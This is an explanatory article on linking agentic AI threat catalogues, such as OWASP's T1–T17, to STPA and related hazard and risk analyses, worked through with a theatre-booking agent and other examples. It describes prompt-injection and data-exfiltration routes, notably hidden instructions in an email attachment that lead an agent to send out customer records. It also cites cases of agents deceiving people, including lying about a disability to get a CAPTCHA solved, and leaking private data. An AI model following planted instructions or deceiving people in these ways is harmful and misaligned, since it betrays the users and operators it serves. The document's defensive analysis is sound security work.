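# Mapping agentic AI threat lists to hazard analyses

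## What threat lists and hazard analyses record

People who build AI systems have two established ways of writing down what could go wrong. A threat list is a security catalogue of what an attacker can do to a system or exploit in it. A hazard analysis starts with the outcomes that must not happen and works back to the actions that could cause them. A crosswalk is a table that links the items of one list to the items of another. An engineer can use a crosswalk between a threat list and a hazard analysis to look up the harm a known attack could do, or the attacks that could lead to a given harm. Filling in the table takes judgement because the two documents record different things.

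An agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools such as email, a database or a shell. If someone asks for a theatre ticket, the model works out the steps, queries the seating plan through one tool, reserves a seat through another and reports back. If it gets the request wrong, it makes a wrong booking, whereas a chatbot would only give a wrong answer.

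### What a threat entry contains

A threat entry is one numbered item in a security catalogue. The examples here come from *Agentic AI* (2025), a catalogue from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes free security guidance. Its seventeen entries are not all of the same kind, but each has an identifier (T1 to T17), a name, a short description and a set of mitigations. The catalogue goes through the entries a second time to add scenarios and a third time to expand the mitigations into step-by-step playbooks.

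T2, Tool Misuse, covers attackers who use deceptive prompts to make an agent abuse its tools without exceeding its permissions. This is awkward for defenders because nobody breaks in, and an access log would show only, for example, that an agent allowed to reserve seats had reserved some.

Six scenarios follow. In the first, which is one sentence long, an attacker manipulates a booking system's function call so that it reserves 500 seats instead of one, "causing financial loss". The title, Parameter Pollution Exploitation, suggests how the attack works. In web security, parameter pollution usually means sending the same field twice with different values, in the hope that the program checks one and uses the other. The scenario omits what the seats are for, how the attacker reached the function call and who loses the money. This is probably the right amount of detail for a catalogue that has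 to serve every kind of agent.

The mitigations for T2 include checks before a tool runs, limits on how often it may run, clear operational boundaries and execution logs. The matching playbook adds isolated environments for tools, permissions that expire after use, and explicit user approval for tool calls that involve money.

The same threat is ASI02 in OWASP's shorter, newer list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, describes it under "how", "example" and "impact", and notes that attackers can influence either the agent's choice of tool or the arguments it passes to the tool. The 500 in the seat-booking case is one such argument.

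### The four steps of STPA

STPA, or System-Theoretic Process Analysis, is a hazard analysis that works from losses to hazards, unsafe control actions and their causes. Its designers wanted it to cover accidents in which every part works as specified. Thomas (2024) gives the example of a spacecraft lander whose legs vibrate as they unfold. The computer receives a touchdown signal while the craft is still in the air and shuts off the thrusters. The lander crashes even though no component is broken and no attacker is involved.

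The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides the method into four steps. The seat-booking case needs a setting before it can go through all four, so suppose a theatre runs the agent and sells its tickets through it.

The analysis opens with losses. A loss is an outcome that the system's stakeholders find unacceptable, stated without its causes. Stakeholders name what they value, and the analyst turns each value into a loss. "Human error" and "brake failure" do not qualify, since both are causes. The range is wide: Leveson and Thomas include damage to reputation and leaks of sensitive information, and slides from INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, put intentional losses under the same definition as accidental ones. The theatre might settle on two:

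- L-1: The theatre loses money.
- L-2: People who want to attend a performance cannot.

OWASP's phrase "financial loss" doesn't specify whose losses count, so somebody has to decide. If the booking system charges the customer for 500 tickets, the customer bears the loss, and the theatre may be better off for a day or two.

Hazards come from the losses, still within the first step. A hazard is a system state that will lead to a loss under worst-case surrounding conditions. For the theatre:

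- H-1: The booking system holds seats that no customer has ordered [L-1, L-2].
- H-2: The booking system holds no seat for a customer who has ordered one [L-1, L-2].

When the hall is half empty, 500 reservations that no customer ordered may expire without causing any loss. On the last night of a popular run, the same reservations make the theatre turn people away while rows of seats stay empty. H-1 is a hazard on both nights because the theatre can design its booking system but not the demand for seats. "The system holds seats" would not be a hazard, since the system has to hold seats in order to work. Reversing a hazard gives a constraint, in this case that the booking system must hold only seats that a customer has ordered.

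The number of hazards to list is less settled than the definition of a hazard. Leveson and Thomas suggest no more than about seven to ten. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, ran a modified STPA on an assistant that recommends hiking trails. They used a language model for much of the listing and identified 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, then merged the hazards into 50. One of the 50 is the lack of a central monitoring dashboard, which by the handbook's criteria looks more like a cause of trouble than a state to avoid. It therefore helps to check the hazards in a crosswalk before its links.

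The second step is to model the control structure in a diagram that shows which parts of the system command others and which parts receive feedback. A control action is a command that one part of a system gives another. In the theatre, the box-office manager can set limits for the agent or suspend it. The agent can send the reservation system the commands Reserve, with a performance and a number of seats, and Release. Confirmations and seat availability come back up as feedback. The customer's message enters from the side as information, without the authority of a command.

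Each controller also has a process model, its internal picture of the thing it controls. For the agent, this includes how many seats the customer ordered and how many the system already holds. Drawing the diagram can expose a flaw before further analysis. For example, if the manager can suspend the agent but sees only a nightly sales report, the manager is unlikely to learn of a problem in time to stop it. An arrow on the diagram also doesn't guarantee obedience. An instruction in the agent's prompt never to book more than ten seats is a control action, but the agent may not follow it.

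In the third step the analyst takes each control action and looks for ways in which it could be unsafe. An unsafe control action is a control action that leads to a hazard because the controller gives it, withholds it, mistimes it or applies it for the wrong duration. Those are the four types, and Reserve goes through them like this:

| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld | UCA-1: The agent does not give Reserve when a customer has placed an order | H-2 |
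| Given | UCA-2: The agent gives Reserve with a seat count above the customer's order | H-1 |
| Too early, too late or out of order | UCA-3: The agent gives Reserve before the customer has decided to buy | H-1 |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Not applicable: Reserve is a single call without a duration | None |

The 500-seat reservation falls under UCA-2. A command to reserve seats is normally harmless, but the number of seats can make it unsafe. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to check every such parameter for values that are excessive, insufficient or in the wrong direction. A hold that outlasts the customer's interest is recorded under the other command, as a Release that comes too late, so the analysis still covers it even though the last row is empty.

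Two of the handbook's wording rules matter when someone later attaches threats to these rows. The first is that an unsafe control action must include the context that makes it unsafe, and that context must be the true state of affairs. "The agent gives Reserve when it wrongly has 500 down as the order" breaks this rule because it includes a cause. The second is that an existing safeguard is no reason to leave a row out. A ten-seat cap in the reservation system might stop UCA-2 from doing harm, but UCA-2 still belongs in the table because STPA is a worst-case method and the cap might fail.

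Leveson and Thomas call the four types provably complete. This claim covers only the categories, so an analyst can still miss a context within one of them.

The fourth step is the first to cover causes. It produces loss scenarios, which describe what leads to an unsafe control action or a hazard. One set of scenarios explains why a controller would give an unsafe command: the controller breaks down, its decision procedure is flawed, another controller sends it an unsafe command, or its process model does not match reality. The other set covers sound commands that are not delivered or carried out properly.

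In one possible scenario for the theatre, a customer's message carries two values for the seat count. The booking page checks the first, and the agent's code passes on the second. The process model now contains an order for 500 seats, so the agent gives Reserve for 500 [UCA-2], and the system holds 499 seats that nobody ordered [H-1].

The handbook describes the most common mistake at this stage as listing a single factor instead of a scenario. Writing only "prompt injection" or "parameter pollution" in the box would be an example. An analyst who does this can easily overlook how several things have to combine. Practitioners also seem to need the most help with this step. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a formal procedure for it, partly to help newcomers who get stuck and partly so that reviewers can find gaps. The procedure leaves the four steps of STPA unchanged.

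### Why the two do not line up

A threat entry describes how a problem enters the system. A hazard is a state that the system must not reach, whatever the cause, so H-1 rightly does not mention an attacker. T2 covers one way the hall can fill with phantom reservations, which is someone tampering with a function call. It does not cover three others. The model may copy a number from the wrong part of a message. Confirmations may go missing, so that the agent repeats a correct one-seat call several hundred times. A faulty update to the reservation system may also turn the agent's request for one seat into 500, in which case there is no unsafe control action.

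The handbook's running example, an automatic brake controller on an aircraft, has the same mixture. The controller may fail to brake after landing because it never receives the signal that the aircraft has touched down. A wet runway, a crosswind, a slow filter or a failed sensor can cause that. If the analysis includes security, it also lists an adversary who fakes the wheel-speed reading, though the cause makes no difference to the passengers.

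Conversely, some of OWASP's examples under T2 relate to neither H-1 nor H-2. In one, an agent extracts customer records and emails them out. In another, an agent sends malicious documents to many recipients. The theatre's analyst would have to go back and check whether a hazard is missing. STPA allows this, since later steps can revise earlier ones.

Threat lists and hazard analyses differ partly because they are built differently. OWASP's catalogue doesn't follow a formal threat-modelling method. It starts from a reference architecture and groups threats by questions about the agent's design, such as whether it plans its own steps, relies on stored memory or uses tools. The catalogue therefore arranges threats by where an attacker could exploit the agent, while a hazard analysis arranges hazards by what someone could lose.

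Threat entries do mention outcomes, but only as illustrations written without knowledge of the system being analysed. The 500-seat example ends in financial loss, and Sotiropoulos gives all but one of the Top 10 items an "impact". In STPA, a threat scenario most closely corresponds to a cause within a loss scenario, two levels below the hazard. A table that pairs T2 directly with H-1 therefore leaves out the command that connects them.

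### Who needs the join

Safety analysts need a threat list because it gives them an easy way to check that they have considered the known attacks. At several points in the fourth step of STPA, Leveson and Thomas have the analyst ask how an adversary could inject, spoof, tamper with or intercept a signal or command (security versions of STPA give this question more room). But they don't list possible answers, and someone who has spent a career on braking systems may not think of instructions hidden in a web page that an agent reads.

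Security engineers need to trace a control to the loss it prevents. STPA supplies most of that path because it links every unsafe control action to a hazard and every hazard to a loss. Linking the threat to an unsafe control action completes the path and can change which standard mitigations look useful. OWASP's mitigations for T2 include limits on how often a tool may run, but these would not prevent UCA-2, because the 500-seat order is a single call. They might well help with the agent that repeats a one-seat call, which is not an attack. A cap on seats per call would stop the tampered order, and so might an approval screen if it shows the number of seats. An engineer who has to justify either control can cite L-1 and L-2 instead of "T2 compliance".

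The join also matters to whoever has to argue that the system is fit to run. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Suppose the theatre's safety case includes the claim that no outsider can fill the hall with phantom reservations. A sceptical reviewer will want to know which attacks the team examined, which command each attack would have to corrupt, and what would stop it. One row of the crosswalk can record those answers, along with a reference to the test in which somebody tried to book 500 seats and the cap blocked the booking.

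## Starting from threats, from losses or from both

The theatre's analyst had a finished threat list and wrote the hazard analysis from scratch. Other teams write both or inherit both, and the order they work in affects what ends up in the table. A team that starts from losses looks for attacks that could cause them, and may overlook an attack that nobody on the team has heard of. If it starts from a threat list instead, it looks for the harm each threat could do, and may overlook harm that needs no attacker. Published methods exist for both starting points, and for keeping two separate lists and joining them later.

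### Losses first

STPA already starts from losses, so the simplest way to add security is to run the same analysis and include attackers among the causes. Young and Leveson (2013) proposed such a method, STPA-Sec, in *Systems thinking for safety and security*. A team of security, operations and domain experts identifies the vulnerable states that could lead to a loss and constrains the system to avoid them. The steps are the same as in STPA until the last one, where the team considers deliberate acts as well as accidental causes.

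Young and Leveson object to treating a threat as the proximate cause of a loss. They would rather examine the structure that let the system reach a state the threat could exploit. Part of the reason is practical. A design team controls its design but knows little about who will attack the system, how skilled they will be or what they will want. If the team plans its defences around a guess about the attacker, it may defend against the wrong one, and an amateur may get in through a simple mistake in the requirements. Losses are easier to list because there are fewer of them and stakeholders can name them. A constraint on a dangerous state also works against every threat that leads there, including threats not yet published. *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (2020) makes much the same point and adds that threats change over time.

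An analyst who starts from losses still has to find the attacks. Altawairqi and Maarek (2019), in *Exploring the Modeling of Attack Strategies for STPA*, complain that STPA guides an analyst through the ways a control loop can fail but gives no guidance on intentional causes. Those causes depend on the attacker's goals and capabilities and on which parts of the system are exposed. They think STPA-Sec doesn't help much because it does not distinguish intentional causes from other causes. Yu, Wagner and Luo (2020), in *An STPA-Based Approach for Systematic Security Analysis*, report a similar complaint from Friedberg and colleagues, who extended the method partly to provide the missing guidance.

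Altawairqi and Maarek suggest filling the gap with attack-defence trees, diagrams that break an attacker's goal into smaller steps and attach countermeasures to them. Their example is an attack on a German steel mill, reported in 2014, in which intruders got in by phishing and left the operators unable to stop a blast furnace. Their STPA analysis lists two losses, three hazards and ten unsafe control actions, such as the computer closing the water pump while the hot-air valve is open. The attacker's intention goes at the top of the tree. Below it, the analyst considers how someone could tamper with each element of the control loop (controller, actuator, controlled process and sensor). The bottom level contains weaknesses in actual components. Breaking the search for attacks into smaller questions is an improvement, but the analyst still has to know what attacks are possible at that level.

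Yu and colleagues instead analysed the system that updates a car's software by looking for causes in each function's algorithm, input, triggering call, computing resources and data link. They found 23 loss scenarios that explain 17 insecure behaviours, and they linked each behaviour to a hazard and a loss. They excluded accidental faults, so their table has only half of what an STPA would normally contain.

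Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) make the fullest losses-first proposal for agents in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*. They apply STPA to agents that use tools and turn the results into rules that software can enforce. Their example is a calendar agent that resolves scheduling conflicts, with tools for listing events, updating an event and sending an email. A user's appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease clashes with a work meeting. With no attacker involved, the agent moves the meeting and reveals the private reason in its email to colleagues.

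The analyst derives the losses from the stakeholders' values, as usual in STPA. One loss for the user is a leak of private information, and one for the other people at the meeting is a delay in hearing about changes. The analyst then looks for behaviour that could lead to each loss and writes requirements to prevent it. For example, notification emails must contain only essential details unless the user authorises more, and the agent must promptly notify all other attendees when it changes an event.

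A language model might follow those two sentences most of the time, but nobody could verify that it always would. Doshi and colleagues therefore rewrite them in terms of data and tool calls. The privacy requirement becomes a rule on data flows: event details are private from people who are not attending, anything derived from private data is at least as private, and an email call must exclude data that is private from the recipient. The notification requirement becomes a rule on sequence, under which one email to each attendee must directly follow every call that updates an event.

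Software outside the agent would intercept each tool call and check it against four sets of rules. It would block some flows, require others, let safe ones through without asking, and refer doubtful ones to the user. These rules can conflict. Doshi and colleagues mention that a cautious developer could forbid all emails once the agent has listed events, but the agent presumably has to list events to find a clash and must then email about the change. A losses-first analysis at least makes such a conflict visible, because it traces each rule to a different stakeholder's loss.

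The software can enforce the privacy rule only if it can identify private data. Doshi and colleagues propose extending the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to tools, so that each tool would have to label its capabilities, the confidentiality of its data and how far its output can be trusted. They tested the idea on a logical model written in Alloy, a language whose analyser checks every possible run up to a fixed length. The analyser quickly found runs in which private data leaked into an external email, but found none once the rules were added. The agent could still create an event, reschedule it and email the participants under the rules. The result is encouraging but applies only to the model. Doshi and colleagues leave building an engine that enforces the rules in real agent frameworks to future work, and its guarantees would depend on correct labels.

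Doshi and colleagues also restrict the approach to agents with a narrow task, because a general-purpose agent can do so many things that nobody can state its safety requirements precisely. For narrow agents, the rules are useful in a crosswalk because they work the same way whether the agent made a mistake or followed an attacker's instructions. A ban on sending private data to the wrong recipient is an example. Doshi and colleagues don't go through a threat catalogue, but someone who did so afterwards would have the fairly small task of finding attacks that could get round the rule, such as a malicious tool that labels private data as public.

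### Losses first, then a catalogue

Analysts have paired STPA with outside threat frameworks before. According to *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026), Pereira and colleagues combined STPA with SP 800-30, a risk assessment guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, to find conflicts between safety and security constraints. MATRA (Modeling Attacks and Threats for Risk Assessment) is a separate method that draws on the same guide. Like STPA, it begins with harm, and it uses threat catalogues at a fixed point later in the procedure.

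*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates its method on OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that can run shell commands, edit files, browse the web, send messages and store long-term memories. In the paper's hypothetical example, a developer runs an online booking platform alone. The developer instructs the agent through the messaging app Telegram and lets it read and answer customers' support emails. The agent can also query the platform's database of customers, bookings and invoices.

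The practitioner first draws a data flow diagram of the system's processes, data stores, outside actors and trust boundaries, then uses it to list assets. In this case the list has seven assets, including the database, the agent's memory and the developer's API credentials.

The impact assessment comes next. The practitioner selects threat sources that have a credible motive and a way in, and asks the stakeholder how bad it would be if each asset lost its confidentiality, integrity or availability. Impact has three grades, based on the size of the disruption and the difficulty of recovery. The practitioner uses the answers to develop impact scenarios, each consisting of an asset, the property it loses and the resulting harm. The developer's deployment has nine scenarios, eight of them rated High. In one, customers' personal data and booking records leave the database.

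A practitioner who chooses threat sources this early makes some of the guesses about attackers that Young and Leveson wanted to postpone. The problem is limited because accidents also count as a source, and Van hamme and colleagues include a case in which the agent corrupts the database without any attacker.

In the third stage, the practitioner builds an attack tree under each impact scenario. The attack objectives sit directly below the scenario, and all of them must succeed for the harm to occur. Below each objective, the practitioner adds techniques from catalogues such as OWASP's agentic list. Each technique leads to vectors, the specific ways of using it in this system, and the data flow diagram shows where it could happen. For example, indirect prompt injection is a technique in which an attacker hides instructions in content that an agent reads, and the agent follows them. In the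 developer's system, one vector is hidden text in an attachment to a support email.

In the last stage, the practitioner uses the tree to rate risk. To rate a vector, they compare the attacker's capability with the skill the vector needs, then consider how likely the attempt is to succeed against existing controls. For example, if a low-capability attacker tries something that takes moderate skill, the match is moderate. The vector's likelihood is then High if no control applies, and Low if the controls leave little chance of success.

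The practitioner combines the vectors in two steps. Within an objective, the highest likelihood counts, since an attacker will take the easiest route. Across objectives, the lowest counts, since the attacker needs all of them:

Likelihood of scenario = the minimum over objectives of (the maximum over vectors within that objective)

A matrix then combines likelihood and impact into a score from 1 to 9, which equals the product of the two ratings when each scale is numbered from 1 to 3. A scenario with High impact can therefore only score 3, 6 or 9.

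Van hamme and colleagues work through an attack by a malicious customer who wants other customers' data. The customer sends a support email with hidden instructions in an attachment. The agent reads it, queries the database through its shell and sends the records out. It could send them with a command-line program such as curl, by email, or by putting the data in the web address of an image in its Telegram reply. Telegram fetches such images automatically, so the developer wouldn't have to click anything. The attacker has two objectives, to manipulate the agent and to get the data out.

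| Controls | Manipulate the agent | Get the data out | Scenario likelihood | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings | High | High | High | 9 |
| Network sandbox | High | High | High | 9 |
| Sandbox, email allow-list and output sanitising | High | Low | Low | 3 |

The sandbox cuts the agent's shell off from the network, which stops curl. But the messaging tool runs outside the sandbox, so email and the Telegram image still work, and the highest likelihood for getting the data out doesn't change. To lower it, the developer has to restrict whom the agent may email and also remove or rewrite suspicious web addresses in its replies. The sandbox is still necessary then, although it didn't change the score on its own, because without it curl would keep the objective at High.

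The other objective stays at High throughout because the agent's job includes reading customers' emails. The lowest-rated objective sets the scenario's likelihood, so the developer only has to lower one of the two, and it makes sense to choose the one that is easier to control. The score cannot go below 3 here, because none of these controls makes a leak less harmful.

The rule is easy to apply, but it underestimates some likelihoods and overestimates others. If an attacker has two independent routes to the same objective and each works half the time, at least one works 75% of the time, but the rule takes the maximum, which is 50%. If the attacker needs two independent objectives and achieves each half the time, they achieve both 25% of the time, but the rule takes the minimum, which is again 50%. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may underestimate risk when several moderate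 paths interact, and they recommend looking at the whole set of feasible vectors as well as the easiest path. The ratings are expert judgements, and nobody tested them by sending the developer's agent a malicious email.

MATRA helps someone building a crosswalk because the analyst consults the catalogue with a specific question already in mind. The analyst adds an entry to the tree only if it helps an attacker achieve an objective, and so doesn't spend time on threats to features the system lacks. The tree also shows where a new attack technique would belong. It does not show which catalogue entries the analyst considered and rejected, so someone has to list those separately.

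The results need two more adjustments to fit the crosswalk described here. An impact scenario such as "customer data leave the database" combines the state of the system with the harm, so the analyst would have to separate the hazard from the loss, as STPA does. The analyst would also have to add an unsafe control action between the attack and the impact, such as the agent emailing customer records to someone who has no right to them.

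A tree is also slightly awkward for this work because each node can have only one parent, as *Risk Assessment Graphs* (Unger, Arzoglou and colleagues, 2023) points out. In MATRA's case study, manipulation of the agent is an objective in every adversarial tree, so the same techniques appear repeatedly. A crosswalk can list a threat once and link it to as many hazards as necessary.

### Separate lists, joined later

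The car industry lists harms and threats separately, with a defined link between them. SAE International's *ISO/SAE21434 Road Vehicles* (2021) sets requirements for managing cybersecurity risk in the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles. Its procedure, threat analysis and risk assessment, uses two kinds of scenario. *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (Marques, Villela and colleagues, 2026) explains them with an example from the standard's annex.

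A damage scenario is an adverse consequence that involves a vehicle or its function and affects a road user. In the example, a car travelling at night at medium speed hits a tree because its headlamps have gone out. A threat scenario is a potential cause of the damage that works by compromising a security property of one or more assets, such as the integrity of a signal. Here, somebody forges the signal that controls the lamps. An attack path describes the steps of the attack. The attacker takes over the navigation unit through Bluetooth and sends malicious signals from it, the car's gateway forwards them, and the lamps receive a command to switch off.

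The team identifies damage scenarios before threat scenarios, so the two analyses are not fully separate, but it combines their ratings only at the end. The damage scenario gets an impact rating, from negligible to severe, for safety, money, operation and privacy. The attack path gets a feasibility rating, from very low to high. The team then combines the two into a risk value from 1 to 5. The crash has a severe impact and the attack has medium feasibility, so the risk is 4. In the annex's other example, an attacker floods the system with messages and the headlamps stay on low beam. The impact is moderate and the feasibility is low, so the risk is 2.

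This arrangement can link one threat to several kinds of damage without merging them. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) describes a separate risk value for each damage scenario in such a case. According to *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026), the standard suggests taking the highest feasibility among the attack paths that lead to the same threat scenario. MATRA treats the vectors within an objective the same way.

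The standard's definition of a threat scenario includes the damage, so analysts have to link each threat to some damage. OWASP's catalogue doesn't require this. The standard's damage list is narrower than the losses in STPA. It covers harm to road users, but an agent's operator may also care about its own losses.

The standard doesn't specify how a team should find attack paths, so Marques and colleagues add CAPEC, a public list of more than 500 attack patterns. For the forged lamp signal, they choose an entry on weakening Bluetooth encryption and calculate a risk of 3, compared with 4 in the standard's example. They attribute the difference to how they rate feasibility and suggest that their figure may be more realistic.

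Their own tables suggest a different explanation. They took the impact rating from the typical severity listed for the attack in CAPEC, which is High, one level below the top. If they had given the crash the top rating, as the standard's example does, their matrix would also have produced 4. The CAPEC rating reflects the usual effect of a Bluetooth attack and doesn't account for a driver whose headlamps go out. Analysts can take attack methods from a catalogue, but they have to base the severity of the harm on the system's own list of losses.

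The Agentic Risk and Capability Framework, presented in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025), works from causes to harm. Khoo, Foo and Lee designed it for organisations that have to oversee many agents. They consider a thorough, customised assessment of every agent unsustainable, and threat modelling too complicated for developers without security training. So a central team writes a general register of risks once, and the developers of each agent select the risks that apply.

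Each entry in the register starts from an element of an agentic system: a component such as memory, a design feature such as access controls, or a capability such as searching the internet. The entry then needs one of three failure modes: the agent itself fails, an outsider manipulates it, or a tool or resource malfunctions. Finally, the entry must lead to at least one of nine categories of hazard. Khoo and colleagues use "hazard" for the resulting impact, such as a data breach or the spread of false information, so their hazards are often closer to losses in STPA than to its hazards.

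The three failure modes are a strength because they put attacks, mistakes and broken tools in the same register. But many combinations make no sense. Khoo and colleagues give the example of a tool malfunction in an agent's instructions, and they advise organisations to keep only risks supported by research or industry cases. This keeps the register manageable but leaves out anything that has not yet happened or been studied.

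The links to hazards can also be very broad. The entry on prompt injection through malicious websites links to all of the safety and security hazards. That is hard to dispute in general, because an agent that follows an attacker's instructions could do almost anything its tools allow, but it is of little use to an owner who wants to know which hazards their particular agent could cause.

The framework has the team narrow the risk register to suit each agent. In one worked example, a hypothetical agent searches the web and writes research reports. The team identifies 38 risks from the register based on the agent's components, design and capabilities. It scores the impact and likelihood of each from 1 to 5, and keeps those that score at least 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood. This leaves ten risks, with 17 associated controls. For another hypothetical agent, which writes and deploys simple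 web applications, the team starts with 48 risks and keeps 25, partly because the agent has more capabilities and partly because its owners set the likelihood threshold at 3.

The shortlist is quick to produce, but the thresholds would worry a safety analyst because a risk with the maximum impact of 5 and a likelihood of 3 would be removed from the research agent's list. The same risk would stay in an STPA analysis, where likelihood doesn't affect what counts as a hazard. An organisation that uses the register as one side of a crosswalk should probably link the register's entries to losses before applying the thresholds, so that it can see which losses it would stop tracking.

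### Choosing an order

It usually makes sense to start with losses and consult a threat catalogue when the analysis reaches causes. Catalogues are free and somebody else maintains them, but none lists the losses that matter to a particular theatre or booking platform. Starting with a short list of losses also reduces the work that follows.

The right amount of analysis between the losses and the catalogue depends on what the team can still change. If the agent has a narrow task and its tools and permissions are still open to discussion, a full STPA is worth the effort because the team can build the resulting constraints into the design. If the agent is already running and the main concern is attack, MATRA will probably produce a useful ranking sooner. The team can then add unsafe control actions for the highest-scoring scenarios.

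There are also good reasons to start from threats. When someone publishes a new attack, organisations urgently need to know whether it affects a system already in use, and the quickest way to find out is to trace that threat forward to the losses it could cause. An organisation with a hundred agents and two analysts may have no realistic alternative to a central register. It should still have the owners of the riskiest agents write down their losses independently, because the general hazard categories don't specify those losses.

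Separate lists suit organisations where safety and security belong to different departments. Each department can use its own methods, provided both analyse the same version of the system and agree on what it includes. Otherwise the safety team may list hazards for an agent that can issue refunds while the security team lists threats to an older version that can't.

Sometimes a team can't redo one of the two documents, for example because a regulator has approved the hazard analysis or a customer's contract specifies the threat list. The team should then leave that document as it is, keep its numbering, and write the other from its own starting point, either threats or losses. If the team instead derives the missing document from the existing one, a match between them isn't evidence of anything, because the team wrote one to fit the other. This holds even though deriving it is faster and produces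 a table in which everything matches.

Suppose the theatre had only OWASP's T2 and drew its list of losses from the outcomes mentioned there. The 500-seat example would give it L-1 but not L-2, in which people cannot attend the performance. The theatre would find L-2 only by talking to ticket buyers or box office staff.

If the hazard analysis is fixed instead and contains only H-1 and H-2, an analyst who searches the catalogue for threats to seat reservations will skip T2's example of the emailed customer records, which neither hazard covers. An analyst who goes through every entry will find it. The analyst then leaves the approved document unchanged for now, records the missing hazard in a separately numbered supplement, and sends the supplement to whoever has the authority to reopen the analysis.

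## Preparing the threat entries

An analyst has to identify the entries in a threat catalogue before working through them all. OWASP has published more than one edition of its list, another project reuses the list's entry numbers, and several entries describe the same attack. Without an agreed set of entries, two people can fill in the row for T16 with different threats in mind, or count one attack as five because it appears under five numbers.

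### Fixing the edition

OWASP's catalogue had fifteen entries in February 2025. Version 1.1, released in December 2025, added two more, for a total of seventeen. T16, Insecure Inter-Agent Protocol Abuse, covers flaws in the standards that agents use to reach tools and other agents. T17, Supply Chain Compromise, covers harmful models, libraries, tools and other components that end up inside an agent. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, call the new version a minor update.

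Version 1.1 still includes OWASP's statement that it left out a supply-chain threat because its list for language models already covers the subject, but the table five pages later includes that threat as T17. An analyst who searches for "supply chain" and stops at the first explanation will leave out T17.

There doesn't seem to be a later edition. Fidelis Security, a security vendor, still describes the taxonomy as T1 through T17, but a vendor's page is weak evidence, so it is worth checking OWASP's own site before starting. Citing the version number is better than citing the date, since people disagree about dates. One playbook, for example, puts version 1.0 in April 2025.

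That playbook causes a bigger problem with the threat numbers. It belongs to MAESTRO, a threat modelling method that examines an agent system in seven layers, from the language model to the other agents the system interacts with. MAESTRO's *Threat Taxonomy* keeps OWASP's T1 to T15 and adds its own threats as T16 to T47. Some of these numbers, such as T23 (the deletion of logs), don't exist in OWASP's list. OWASP also uses T16 and T17, but they may not mean the same as the playbook's.

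The playbook states that its threat numbers, such as "T16", are local to the project and asks anyone who cites them elsewhere to say where they come from. People tend to leave this note behind when they copy the numbers into a spreadsheet. Writing "OWASP T16" may not identify the source, because the playbook credits another OWASP guide for its material.

Even entries with the same number can differ slightly between the two lists. In the playbook, T12 covers corrupted communication between agents or with the outside world, including email, whereas OWASP limits it to channels between agents. The playbook also lists the supply chain as an indicator of T13, Rogue Agents, which made sense when there was no T17. A team moving from fifteen entries to seventeen therefore has to add two rows and check whether some of its T13 scenarios now belong under T17.

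The team should save a copy of the catalogue, include the edition in each identifier (for example, OWASP-1.1-T16), and paste the full definition next to it. Threats that the team adds itself need a different prefix so that readers don't mistake them for OWASP entries. The playbook suggests ORG-T1.

### Sorting the entries by what they name

OWASP's catalogue arranges its entries by points of attack, but the entries are of several kinds. Some describe a way in for an attacker, and others describe an abused capability, an unsafe behaviour, a missing safeguard or a failure of human review. The table below labels each entry with the kind that best fits its definition.

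| Entry | Kind | What it names |
|---|---|---|
| T1 Memory Poisoning | Way in | False data placed in the agent's memory |
| T2 Tool Misuse | Abused capability | Tools the agent is allowed to use |
| T3 Privilege Compromise | Abused capability | Permissions the agent holds, inherits or can raise |
| T4 Resource Overload | Abused capability | The agent's capacity to start costly work |
| T5 Cascading Hallucination Attacks | Unsafe behaviour | The agent invents something and later steps build on it |
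| T6 Intent Breaking & Goal Manipulation | Way in | Planted instructions that change the agent's goal |
| T7 Misaligned & Deceptive Behaviors | Unsafe behaviour | The agent breaks a rule or deceives someone to reach a goal |
| T8 Repudiation & Untraceability | Missing safeguard | Records of what the agent did and why |
| T9 Identity Spoofing & Impersonation | Way in | A false or stolen identity |
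| T10 Overwhelming Human in the Loop | Failure of human review | Reviewers with more requests than they can check |
| T11 Unexpected RCE and Code Attacks | Abused capability | Writing and running code |
| T12 Agent Communication Poisoning | Way in | False messages between agents |
| T13 Rogue Agents in Multi-Agent Systems | Unsafe behaviour | A malicious or compromised agent acts outside normal monitoring |
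| T14 Human Attacks on Multi-Agent Systems | Abused capability | Delegation and trust between agents |
| T15 Human Manipulation | Failure of human review | Users who act on the agent's word without checking |
| T16 Insecure Inter-Agent Protocol Abuse | Way in | Flaws in the protocols that connect agents and tools |
| T17 Supply Chain Compromise | Way in | A harmful component inside the agent |

Some of these entries fit more than one category. T3 depends on weak permission management, so it could also be classed as a missing safeguard. T6 could be an abused capability, since the attacker exploits the agent's ability to plan. The analyst can note a second choice and move on, because the sorting is mainly meant to show what each entry leaves open. T1 describes how false data gets into the agent but not which command the agent then gives. The 500-seat example needed so many added details because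 T2 names the tools without specifying how the attacker reached them.

In *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) make a related criticism, that most threat classifications sort by one dimension at a time, such as the component or the type of attack. But an attack may enter at one point, corrupt a second and do its damage at a third. They instead give each family of threats separate labels for the part of the system affected, the boundary crossed, the security property violated and the kinds of agent researchers have tried it on.

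Entries that describe behaviour need the most care. T7, for example, has two definitions. OWASP's summary table describes agents that develop misaligned strategies "without direct malicious input", but the detailed description begins with attackers who exploit prompt injection or the model's tendency to get round constraints. None of the five scenarios that follow mentions an attacker. In one, an agent hires a person to solve a CAPTCHA and falsely claims to have impaired vision.

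OWASP's worked examples also include both failures caused by an agent's own priorities and failures caused by an attacker. A home-security agent approves suspicious access requests because it puts users' convenience ahead of security. An office assistant follows an attacker's hidden instructions to email data out while showing the user a good summary.

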